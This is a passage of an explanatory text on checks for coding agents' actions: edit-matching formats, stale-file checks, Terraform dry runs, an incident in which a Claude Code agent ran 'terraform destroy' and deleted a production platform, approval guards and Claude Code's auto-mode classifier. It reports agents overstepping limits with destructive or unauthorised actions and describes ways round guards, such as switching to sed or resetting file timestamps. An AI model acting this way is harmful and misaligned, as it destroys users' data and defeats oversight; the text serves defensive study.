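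Meanwhile, a colleague adds one line near the top of the file. The marker is now on line 40 and the function on lines 41 to 53, so the edit deletes the marker and leaves the function's old last line, `return total`, below the new version, where it never runs. The file is still valid Python and the refund amounts are still correct, so no error appears and a test of the amounts would pass, but customers can now trigger refunds too.

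A search-and-replace edit contains both the old and new text of the function, and software looks for the old text in the file. After the colleague's insertion, it finds the function one line lower and replaces the right lines. If the colleague had changed the function itself, say by indenting it further, an exact search would find nothing and the edit would fail without changing the file. The agent could then read the file again and write a new edit.

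Files often shift like this when several agents work on the same code. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a system for running coding agents in parallel, gives the example of one agent inserting a three-line helper at the top of a file while another changes a function 40 lines below.

Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 real Python files, in several formats and with many disturbances, for a total of 23,040 trials. One of the formats, the unified diff, quotes unchanged lines around each change so that software can find where to apply it. Fuzzy matching accepts text that is similar to the quoted text but not identical. The table shows the results for edits that change one place in a disturbed file.

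| How the edit finds its target | Applied correctly | Refused | Applied wrongly, no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring whitespace | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Quoted text, fuzzy match | 97.7% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5–53.6% | 46.4–62.5% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

Line numbers are so bad because they give the software nothing to compare with the file, since any long enough file has a line 40. Function names have a milder version of the same problem, because two classes in one file can each have a function called `save`. Edits that named the function to replace hit the wrong one 12.7% of the time, even when nobody had changed the file.

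Quoting the text to be replaced is safe only if the software refuses to act when that text appears more than once. When Althoubi let the software change the first match instead, the silent error rate for exact matching rose from zero to 2.0%. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), a study of edit formats, also used a first-match rule, and 11 of its 97 search-and-replace edits went wrong, all because the quoted text occurred more than once in the document.

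Fuzzy matching gets worse when one edit changes several places. Each place then has less quoted text to identify it, and the silent error rate rises from 2.3% to 39.3%. The matcher rejected none of these edits, so it applied every wrong match to the file.

### A guard that refuses when unsure

Althoubi's remedy for edits, Robust-Apply, combines these methods. It rejects an edit that quotes too little text. Otherwise it looks for an exact match, then for a match that ignores whitespace, and applies the edit if there is exactly one. If there isn't, it scores the most similar passages in the file and applies the edit to the highest-scoring one only if its score is at least 0.90 and at least 0.20 above the next highest.

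Suppose a file contains two refund functions, one for cards and one for vouchers, that differ in only a few lines. An edit with slightly outdated text might score 0.95 against the first and 0.88 against the second. The best match is above 0.90, but Robust-Apply rejects the edit because the margin is only 0.07. Taking the highest score would probably select the right function here, but that method would not detect the cases where it selects the wrong one.

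Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it correctly applied only 51% of the single-place edits on disturbed files, compared with 98% for fuzzy matching. Over 1,000 such edits, it would make roughly 470 fewer correct edits than fuzzy matching and 23 fewer silent errors, or about 20 correct edits lost for each error prevented. After a refused edit, the agent has to reread the file and try again, which may be worthwhile in payment code but irritating in a draft. When the file hasn't changed, no correct edits are lost if the edits quote their target. Althoubi recommends fuzzy matching only when a reliable check, such as a good set of tests, follows the edit.

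Robust-Apply's check is source inspection in the strict sense because it compares the edit with the current file, just as GM's wire touched the nut itself.

Many coding agents already do something similar. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven agent systems as of July 2026 and found that nine locate edits by matching text. The 99.1% figure therefore applies to a method that most of these tools don't rely on, and their practical choice is how strictly to match. Claude Code, OpenHands and Mistral Vibe require one exact match. OpenCode and Hermes try nine increasingly loose strategies in turn, and OpenCode accepts a similarity of 0.65 on one of them. That number is not directly comparable with Althoubi's 0.90, because the measures may differ. When an edit fails to match, Google's Gemini CLI uses a language model to repair it. This can save a good edit, but it might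 also apply a wrong edit without reporting an error.

Line numbers can also be made safe by attaching a code that the tool checks. *hashline edit*, the documentation for one editing tool, describes line references such as `42#VK`, where the two letters are computed from the line's contents. Before editing, the tool recomputes the code and rejects the edit if it differs. There are 256 possible codes, so if they are evenly spread, a changed line would keep its old code about once in 256 times. *Hashline vs Replace*, by nwyin, reports that the developer Can Bölük found that coding agents do better with such references than with plain text replacement.

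### Checking that the agent has seen the current file

Other checks test whether the agent has read the current version of the file. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that records when the agent read a file and rejects an edit if the file's modification time is more than 50 milliseconds later. Another system, in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), also requires the agent to have read the whole file.

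In the refund example, either check would have stopped the edit by line number, because the colleague had changed the file. Either would also have stopped the search-and-replace edit, which would have worked. But the checks also catch a problem that matching the target text misses. If a colleague renames something the new function depends on, in a part of the file that the edit doesn't quote, the quoted text will still match and the edit will break the program.

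The tools also differ in how they detect a change to a file. *Aegis OS* describes how an agent could rewrite a file at the same size, then restore its old modification time to hide the change. *Orchestral AI* (2026) instead uses a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so resetting the time doesn't hide the change. Althoubi's guards are designed for an agent that makes mistakes but doesn't try to evade the guards.

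According to the description given to the model, OpenCode's edit tool returns an error if the agent hasn't read the file first. But *Harness Engineering* found no code in the tool that tracks what the agent has read.

### The refusal as feedback

As with the shop's gate, a refusal that includes its reason also gives the model feedback. When an agent tries to edit an unread file, the tool in *Orchestral AI* returns an instruction to read the file and copy the exact text to be changed. Althoubi's checks return the suspected flag, or the ambiguous match and its runner-up.

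Agents don't always recover from clean failures, though Althoubi is right to call them recoverable. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes an agent that tried to replace text in one file 183 times without success, until it reached its spending limit. When such replacements fail, according to *CODESTRUCT* (2026), it is usually because the quoted text occurs several times or differs from the file in whitespace. If the error message states only that the text wasn't found, the model has to guess which difference prevented the match.

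Some systems limit this kind of repetition. After three identical calls in a row, OpenCode asks the user whether to continue, while Gemini CLI stops the loop after five.

When a model reaches its length limit in the middle of a tool call, Pi, another of the eleven systems, rejects all the calls in that message without running any of them. The model may not notice that the call was cut off, and software can often patch up the fragment so that it looks complete. A patched call to write a file could then pass every check on its form while containing only half of the text.

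### Errors that a valid action can still contain

Althoubi's errors are artificial, and the mix may be quite different in real work. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of agents on realistic tasks, sorted failed shell calls by cause. Errors in the command or script accounted for 53.3%, and missing resources or paths for 27.3%. It counted calls that had visibly failed, so its figures, like Althoubi's artificial errors, can't show how common silent failures are. None of the three checks tests whether a file exists. Althoubi suggests extending the method to file operations, by confirming that a path exists, and to database changes, by testing them against the database's rules before they become final.

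Althoubi tried the checks on 42 commands and 9 edits from one of Anthropic's Claude models, and all of them were valid. This sample gives some evidence about false positives but none about recall, since there were no errors to catch. It also doesn't show that the model's errors are very rare, because a model that gets 5% of its commands wrong would still produce 42 valid ones in a row about one time in nine. All the tests ran on a single Linux machine, and the edits were to Python code.

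The most important limit is that the checks don't test whether an action is wise. The command `rm -r backups` is well formed, the program exists and the flag is real, so it passes all three checks and deletes the backups. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the failures they studied came from errors of knowledge, such as misread evidence, and an agent that has misunderstood its situation can still write valid commands.

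Checks on one tool also don't stop an agent from making the same change with another. The command `sed -i '40,52d' refunds.py` deletes lines 40 to 52 of a file, whatever they contain. It passes all three shell checks, although it finds its target by line number, the method that corrupted nearly every disturbed file in the edit benchmark. Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the systems in *Harness Engineering*, makes all its edits through shell commands. An agent that has both a guarded edit tool and a shell could switch to `sed` after the edit tool rejects a few of its edits.

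### Removing the error from the tool

Sometimes a designer can change the tool so that the mistake is harder to make. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) borrows Shingo's term for this and advises developers to "Poka-yoke your tools" by changing the arguments a tool accepts.

Schluntz and Zhang give an example from an agent they built for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The agent's tools accepted relative file paths, which start from the current folder, and the model made mistakes with these paths after the agent had moved to another folder. Schluntz and Zhang changed the tools to require absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system, and report that the model then used them "flawlessly".

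A relative path has the same weakness as a line number, because what it refers to can change after the model last looked. If two folders each contain a file called `config.py`, the path `config.py` can lead to the wrong one without any error. An absolute path means the same thing wherever the agent is. A tool could compare the agent's current folder with the expected one before each edit, which would be source inspection, but requiring absolute paths makes that comparison unnecessary. This requirement is a way of arranging the work so that mistakes are less likely, which Tsuda lists separately from inspection. An absolute path can still name the wrong file if the model has misunderstood the task. Schluntz and Zhang give no error counts.

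*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, provides a newer case by comparing runs in which OpenAI's Codex agent had only a shell with runs in which it also had a few dedicated tools. In one task the agent had to write a note containing an apostrophe, which Bash also uses to mark the beginning and end of text. With only the shell, the agent took ten steps to recover from the resulting errors. It needed one call when it had a file-writing tool, which encodes the text before it reaches the shell.

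In another task, similar quoting errors kept the shell-only agent from reading how a database was organised. It then filled some fields with NULL, which marks a missing value, where the task required something else. With a dedicated database tool, the agent looked at the existing rows first and got the fields right. The shell-only agent's last command ran, so it would presumably have passed the syntax, existence and flag checks.

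## Dry runs: previewing an infrastructure change before applying it

The command `rm -r backups` passes every check on its form because those checks don't cover what it would delete. A dry run reports what an action would change without making the change, so here it would list the backups that the command would delete.

Dry runs are common in managing cloud infrastructure, the servers, networks and databases that a company rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). HashiCorp's tool Terraform includes one in its normal workflow. The user describes the infrastructure that should exist, and Terraform works out the changes needed to make the real infrastructure match, then makes them.

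### How Terraform makes a plan

Suppose the shop's description contains one database, but its AWS account holds a dozen. Terraform has to know which one the description refers to, so it keeps a record, called the state, that pairs each item in the description with the identity of a real object. By default this record is a file on the user's computer. HashiCorp's *State*, a page of Terraform's documentation, warns that users risk losing the record that way and recommends shared remote storage.

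According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform makes a plan by looking up the current state of the objects it manages, comparing the description with what it finds, and listing the actions that would remove the differences. If the shop takes the server out of its description, the plan lists one deletion. If a colleague has resized the server by hand, the plan lists a change back to the old size. In a separate destroy mode, Terraform plans the deletion of everything it manages.

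If the record is missing or wrong, the plan will be wrong too. Without a record, Terraform doesn't detect the shop's existing database, so it plans to create a second one. If the record belongs to another project, destroy mode plans to delete that project.

### What a saved plan guarantees

A plan made without further options is speculative, which means Terraform prints it but won't apply it. When the user later runs `terraform apply`, Terraform makes a new plan, shows it and waits for approval. The new plan can differ from the earlier one, so HashiCorp advises checking the final plan before applying it.

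The user can instead save the plan to a file and pass that file to the apply command. Terraform then carries out the actions in the file without asking for confirmation because, as HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains, it treats passing the file as the approval. A saved plan therefore guarantees that the actions available to read are the ones that run, but not that anyone read them.

Terraform rejects a saved plan if its record has changed since the plan was saved. According to an answer on HashiCorp's forum, under *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, every version of the record carries a serial number, which goes up with each new version, and a lineage, an identifier that stays the same for the whole series. The saved plan contains both, and they must match those of the latest version when the user applies it. If the shop's agent saves a plan at serial 18 and a colleague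 then applies another change, the record moves to serial 19 and Terraform rejects the agent's plan as stale. HashiCorp says the hosted version of Terraform discards such plans automatically.

This check compares two versions of the record and doesn't look at the infrastructure itself. Suppose the colleague copies customer orders into a database that the plan will delete. The copying doesn't involve Terraform, so the serial stays at 18 and Terraform still applies the plan.

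The confirmation prompt is optional too. With `-auto-approve`, Terraform makes a plan and applies it at once, including any deletions. The option `-input=false` is safer because it turns off all prompts, so Terraform treats the answer as no and the operation fails.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026 a coding agent used Terraform to delete the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club's course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Alexey Grigorev (2026), the engineer supervising the agent, describes the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

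Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS with Claude Code. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he added the new site to the existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers, and Terraform's record was still on the old one.

At about 10 p.m. he started the deployment and let the agent run the plan and then the apply command without reading the plan himself. A long list of new resources appeared, which puzzled him because the platform already existed, so he stopped the agent and asked why. The new computer had no record of the existing resources, so Terraform was building everything from scratch. He cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates.

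He then told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's own command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile he fetched the Terraform folder, including its record, from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. When the agent unpacked the folder, the old record, which described the production platform, replaced the new one. Later the agent reported that it couldn't finish the clean-up this way and would run `terraform destroy`, which it described as "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev assumed that Terraform would remove only what it had just created, so he let the command run. The command deleted the production platform, including its database, network and load balancers. AWS support restored the data about a day later.

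Both commands involved a preview. The first preview helped somewhat, although Grigorev took in the list only when the apply was already running. For the second command, Terraform must have worked out a plan before destroying anything, and that plan would have included the production database. Grigorev doesn't mention anyone reading the plan, and his timeline describes the command as auto-approve, so nobody had to. He blames himself for treating the plan, apply and destroy commands as work he could delegate, which he says removed the last layer of safety.

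Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but by the time of the deletion the record was no longer missing. It covered the whole production platform, and nobody checked whether it contained only duplicates, which was the only case in which the clean-up was safe. The agent had reported identifying the duplicates, so it presumably had a list to compare with the record, and the production database should not have been on that list.

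Terraform's check on saved plans would have helped only if the agent had saved a destroy plan before unpacking the folder. The new computer had started a new record with its own lineage, so Terraform would have refused to apply that plan to the old record. A destroy plan made after the old record replaced the new one would have passed the check, and only a person or program examining its contents could have caught the problem.

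Grigorev has since moved the record to shared storage. Agents no longer run Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan and runs every destructive action himself. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. It blocks deletion even when nobody reads the plan, though he notes that a person can still switch it off from the command line, and presumably an agent with his permissions could too.

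### Which kind of inspection a dry run is

A dry run predicts a result, and reading that prediction is judgment inspection of a rehearsal. It becomes source inspection of the real step only if something acts on the finding before the step runs and the relevant conditions have not changed since the rehearsal. In Grigorev's case, nothing acted on the second plan.

A program can act on the finding instead of a person. Terraform can output a saved plan as JSON, so a short program could read the plan and reject it if it deletes a database. Such a program would have stopped the agent's `destroy`. It would also stop the shop from retiring an old database, and a person would then have to decide.

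The preview also has to show the detail that separates a right action from a wrong one. In the shop, the preview "delete customer Ana Reis, 1 record" is accurate for both record 4417 and record 4471. A reader can catch the error only if the preview includes the email address and they compare it with the one on the request.

If the finding goes back to the model, the dry run also serves as informative inspection of the model's step. There is some evidence that agents can use such findings. *StateMirror* (2026) tests software that warns about faulty tool calls by coding agents before the calls run. Over 3,829 actions, the software issued 50 warnings, and 46 of the calls it flagged then failed immediately. In another test, on 475 runs of an agent using the model Qwen3.8, it found errors worth acting on in 79 runs. When it blocked these calls, the agent wrote a replacement in all but one case.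 As with invalid shell commands, though, most of these calls would probably have failed harmlessly, whereas the agent's `terraform destroy` ran without an error.

### Rehearsals in Kubernetes and in a database

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can perform dry runs on its own server. Users manage Kubernetes by sending the server requests to create, change or delete objects. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a server-side dry run puts a request through every normal stage except the last, which is saving the result. Those stages include admission controllers, which are add-on checks that can alter or reject a request. The server then returns the object it would have saved, or an error if the request breaks a rule.

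A client-side dry run, by contrast, prints the request without sending it. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), which proposed the server-side version, kept the client-side one as the default for compatibility, so an agent that used the plain `--dry-run` option would not have learned how the server would respond.

Kubernetes's server-side dry run has two drawbacks for agents. It requires the same permission as the real request, so an agent that can preview a deletion can also carry it out. Kubernetes also handles most requests one object at a time. If an agent previews creating a namespace, which groups objects like a folder, and then previews creating an object inside it, the second preview should fail because the first saved nothing.

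A database transaction goes further than a dry run. It groups changes so that they take effect together when the user commits them, and until then the user can look at the result and cancel. The shop's agent could delete record 4471 inside a transaction and have software read back the email address of the deleted row. If the address didn't match the request, the software would cancel the transaction, which would restore the record.

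Here the software inspects the changed data instead of a prediction. Although the deletion has already run, this still counts as source inspection because it comes before the commit, which is when the harm occurs. Databases normally also prevent other users from altering a row that an open transaction has changed, so those users have to wait. The wait is acceptable for a comparison that takes milliseconds, but not for a person who will review the deletion the next morning.

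| Preview | What there is to inspect | Whether the target can change before the real step |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform, speculative plan | Predicted actions | Yes, and the final plan may differ |
| Terraform, saved plan | The actions that will run | Yes, but Terraform refuses the plan if its record has changed |
| Kubernetes, server-side dry run | The object the server would save | Yes, unless the real request carries a version number |
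| Database transaction | The changed data | Normally not, for the rows it has changed |

### The gap between check and use

Suppose the shop's agent looks at Ana's account, finds no unpaid order and takes ten seconds to write the deletion. If she places an order in that time, the deletion is a defect even though the check was correct. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program checks that a file is safe to open, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it.

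Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this problem in agents, starting with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel, chat and office tools. They removed tasks built around malicious instructions and tasks with only one tool call, which left 66. They counted a task as vulnerable if an early call read something and a later call relied on it being unchanged. Fifty-six of the 66 tasks were vulnerable.

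They tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of calls, which GPT-4o had identified from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own call sequences and 14% in those the agent actually planned.
- Fusing a risky pair into a single tool reduced the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

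With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from roughly eight to five, too small a difference to rely on. Lilienthal and Hong think the monitor did badly because it had only the tools' descriptions, not the request or the plan.

Fusing the check and the change has the clearest effect, but it means the model can't think between them. It therefore suits decisions that someone can state in advance, such as "delete the account if it has no unpaid orders". These figures count opportunities for harm, not actual harm. Whether anything changes during the gap depends on how many other people and programs are working on the same data.

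*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only two papers in this category: Lilienthal and Hong's, and a study of agents that operate web browsers.

The browser study, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one test, the agent has to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500, but the price changes to $700 while the model is thinking. All ten agents failed the tests in which data changed like this.

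Seven of the agents click at screen coordinates, and they also failed when a pop-up or advert moved into the place of the intended button. Coordinates, like line numbers in a file, identify a position whose contents can change. The three agents that select a page element by its identity avoided this failure.

Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor to one of the agents. It records changes to the page while the model plans, and if it has recorded any when the agent is about to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user. All 14 tests triggered the problem without the monitor, but none did in ten runs of each with it. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference.

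The monitor cuts the gap from around 10 seconds, the time spent planning, to about 0.13 seconds. Its perfect score is weaker evidence of how it would perform in ordinary use, because each test was designed around a change, and a monitor that stops at almost any change would do well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a refreshed advert, can also stop the agent.

### Re-checking at the moment of the write

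The gap closes completely only if the system that holds the data does the check and the change as one operation, called a conditional write. In the shop, the tool could send the database a single command to delete record 4471 if its email address is the one on the request. The stranger's address doesn't match, so the database deletes nothing. It reports zero deleted rows, not an error, so the tool has to treat zero as a refusal and tell the model. Otherwise the agent might tell Ana that her data is gone.

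Version numbers do the same job without naming a particular field. Each Kubernetes object has a `resourceVersion`, which changes whenever the object does. A client that wants to replace an object sends back the version it read, and if the object has changed since, the server returns a conflict error and leaves the object unchanged. The client has to read the object again. The version is optional for a partial update, so an agent that leaves it out loses the protection.

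A condition on the version number blocks the deletion after any change to the record, even if a colleague has only corrected Ana's postcode. A condition on the email address allows the deletion in that case, but it would also allow it if the colleague had marked the account as under investigation. Matching quoted text before a file edit, which Althoubi tested, is a condition of this second kind.

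Browsers offer nothing equivalent yet. Jiang and colleagues propose letting an agent submit a click together with a precondition, such as the identity of the button, so that the browser clicks only if the precondition still holds.

Some designers extend the file tools' rule of reading before editing to every kind of write. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) counts a run as safe only if, among other conditions, a read of the relevant state comes before every write. An hour-old read would appear to meet that condition, so the rule also needs a version number.

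A version number also doesn't catch a wrong choice of record. If the agent picks 4471, reads its current version and deletes it with that version attached, the deletion succeeds because the stranger's record hasn't changed. The condition on the email address catches this error because the address comes from Ana's request, not from the record the agent read.

### Effects that a preview leaves out

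Some actions can't be rehearsed faithfully because the rehearsal itself would have effects. For example, certain Kubernetes add-ons are outside services that the server calls during a request, and such a call may change something elsewhere. Kubernetes therefore rejects a dry run that would trigger an add-on with side effects, so the user learns that no preview is available. This relies on the add-ons' developers to declare those effects correctly.

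A dry run also can't show effects that begin after it ends. When a user deletes a Kubernetes object, for example, separate programs may start cleaning up related resources at any time and in any order. Values that the server generates, such as names and network addresses, are likely to differ in the real run, so an agent shouldn't use the previewed ones in its next call. Grigorev similarly hadn't expected the automated snapshots to disappear with the database, and a plan that listed only the database's deletion might not have warned him.

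Messages are even harder to preview. A preview can show an email's text and recipients, but not whether the customer will forward it or cancel an order because of it. If the message is a by-product of another action, the preview may omit it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) includes tasks in which a user asks an agent to move a meeting that outside partners attend, and the agent makes a mistake if it sends them new invitations that the user didn't ask for. A preview that showed only the meeting's new time wouldn't show those invitations.

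The benchmark tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs the agent made a change that the user hadn't authorised, and in 7.6% such a change was visible outside the organisation. To detect these changes, the scoring software lists every write with its target, the fields it modifies and whether it reaches an outsider. A preview with the same contents would reveal the extra invitations before they went out, if a person or program compared it with the request.

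A preview would help less with ambiguous requests, where agents acted without asking first in 38.8% of runs. In one of these tasks, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but the thread contains two emails from Alice with that subject. A preview of either one shows the right sender, subject and recipient, with no sign that the other exists.

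## Approval of a proposed action by a model or a person

Many agent systems rely on an approval step for cases that a preview can't settle, such as the two "Q3 Plan" emails. After the model writes a tool call, a person or a second model reviews it and allows or blocks it before software runs it. The approver can consider whether the user would want the action at all, which a syntax check or a comparison of email addresses can't do.

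### People who approve almost everything

Anthropic built Claude Code to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. According to its post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't show that users are careless, because most calls are harmless. If one call in 1,000 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of calls.

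Anthropic commissioned an experiment that gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor changed the text of a permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

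The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database and may have been less careful. The lower stakes don't explain the decline over a session, since they stayed the same throughout. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. It compares two hypothetical guards for the same agent, one that asks the reviewer five times and one that asks about hundreds of routine actions. By the three-hundredth request, the reviewer approves out of habit and lets a malicious action through, so the guard that makes more requests produces the worse outcome. AHRQ had a similar concern about devices that raise too many alarms.

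Prompts also leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent run all actions without asking. In 31, some of them among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line, while file edits often come with a preview of the change.

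Many users respond by removing the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run any code. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so removing prompts doesn't always mean that people have stopped watching.

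### A guard that ends the run and a guard that explains

A second model doesn't tire, so several systems use one as the approver. They differ in what happens after a block.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard of this kind on agents with skills, which are reusable written instructions for a type of task. Skills helped agents with legitimate tasks, but also made them more likely to take unsafe actions when the user's request was harmful. One agent that had refused to microwave a phone did so after receiving a skill.

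The guard is a language model that receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete proposed call and a description of the tool. It returns "allow" or "block". A block ends the run, so the agent cannot try something else. If the guard crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, the system also treats that as a block, which engineers call failing closed.

The table gives the results for agents with skills. A run is unsafe if the agent carried out at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules.

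| Benchmark | Unsafe runs on harmful requests, without and with guard | Accuracy on legitimate tasks, without and with guard |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (simulated household tasks) | 86.7%, 44.0% | 70.3%, 67.6% |
| AgentHarm (tasks with several tools) | 30.7%, 6.9% | 79.0%, 71.9% |
| LPS-Bench (computer tasks) | 66.2%, 20.0% | 60.0%, 52.3% |

The guard prevented many unsafe runs but lowered accuracy on legitimate tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 points. On LPS-Bench, this drop erased most of the gain from the skills, since agents without skills or a guard scored 50.8%. The scores without the guard are identical to those of Qwen3-30B, one of the five models in the study, so this test apparently covered only that model.

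On LPS-Bench, agents with the guard achieved the harmful goal in 3.1% of runs, but 20.0% of runs contained an unsafe action. Ending the run at a blocked call prevents any later actions but doesn't undo an unsafe call that the guard allowed earlier.

SPARC, a component of IBM's Agent Lifecycle Toolkit, returns its findings to the agent. As Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*, describe it, SPARC checks a proposed call in three ways:

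- Fixed rules test its form. They catch tools that don't exist, missing or unknown arguments, and values of the wrong type.
- One or more language models judge its meaning, including whether the agent chose a suitable tool, whether the values come from the conversation or are made up, and whether an earlier step is missing.
- A conversion step changes dates, currencies and other units into the format the tool expects.

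If SPARC rejects a call, the agent receives the type of problem, the evidence for it and a suggested correction, and then tries again.

Zhang and colleagues' guard is like a shop gate that refuses a call without explanation, but it also ends the run, so Ana's request would go unanswered. SPARC is like the gate that returns the reason for a refusal, so it adds informative inspection to the guard's judgment inspection.

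Wright and colleagues tested SPARC on airline customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. The average success rate rose from 47.0% to 48.5%, and the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 26% to 30%. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks, so the second gain is two tasks. They don't report how often SPARC blocks a correct call. The success rates include the effect of any such mistakes, but the size of that effect can't be determined from them.

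The conversion step can itself introduce an error. If a customer writes 03/04 to mean 3 April and the software reads it as 4 March, the corrected call passes every format check but books the wrong flight.

An agent that gets another try can also reach the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for an alternative after a denial. This helps if the user objected to one permission, such as access to a file with secrets, but can feel like overreach if the user objected to the whole idea. Zhang and colleagues' guard avoids this problem because the agent gets no second attempt.

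### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a model called the classifier. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and most other actions, but not read-only tools or edits inside the project folder.

The classifier first runs a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags a call, the same model checks the call again, reasoning step by step. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user, or ends the run if there is no user to ask.

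The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker could hide instructions in them. As a result, if the agent proposes canceling a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback.

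The shop's agent would run into this drawback. The classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it would have Ana's request and the call to delete record 4471, but not the search result showing her record. It couldn't detect that 4471 belongs to someone else. It would have the same information about a call to delete her actual record, 4417. An example from Anthropic suggests that it would block both calls. When a user asked an agent to "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the closest name, Anthropic wanted the classifier to stop it because the user hadn't named that job.

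Anthropic published error rates for each stage:

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Artificial attempts to leak data missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls an action overeager when the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant number for ordinary use, but it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of them misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

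In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no rewording that did more good than harm.

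Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026 and published a comparison of the mode's classifier with human review. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that 1,053 testers also reviewed. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that it had allowed.

By these counts, a tester would also have added little as a second check. Testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, testers would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed were evidently also harder for people to recognise.

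Anthropic was testing its own product, and the study used commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, which are easier to catch than the overeager actions. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

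Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. When Anthropic's server is responsible for checking an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, so it fails closed like Zhang and colleagues' guard. The page also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

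### Ten bad calls in 10,000

A checker with high recall can be wrong nearly every time it blocks a call, because bad calls are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are bad, and a checker has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It blocks nine bad calls and lets one through. It also blocks 5% of the 9,990 good calls, or about 500, so under 2% of its blocks are correct.

The table repeats the calculation using the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode, with recall taken from the 52 overeager actions. The figure of 10 bad calls is still invented.

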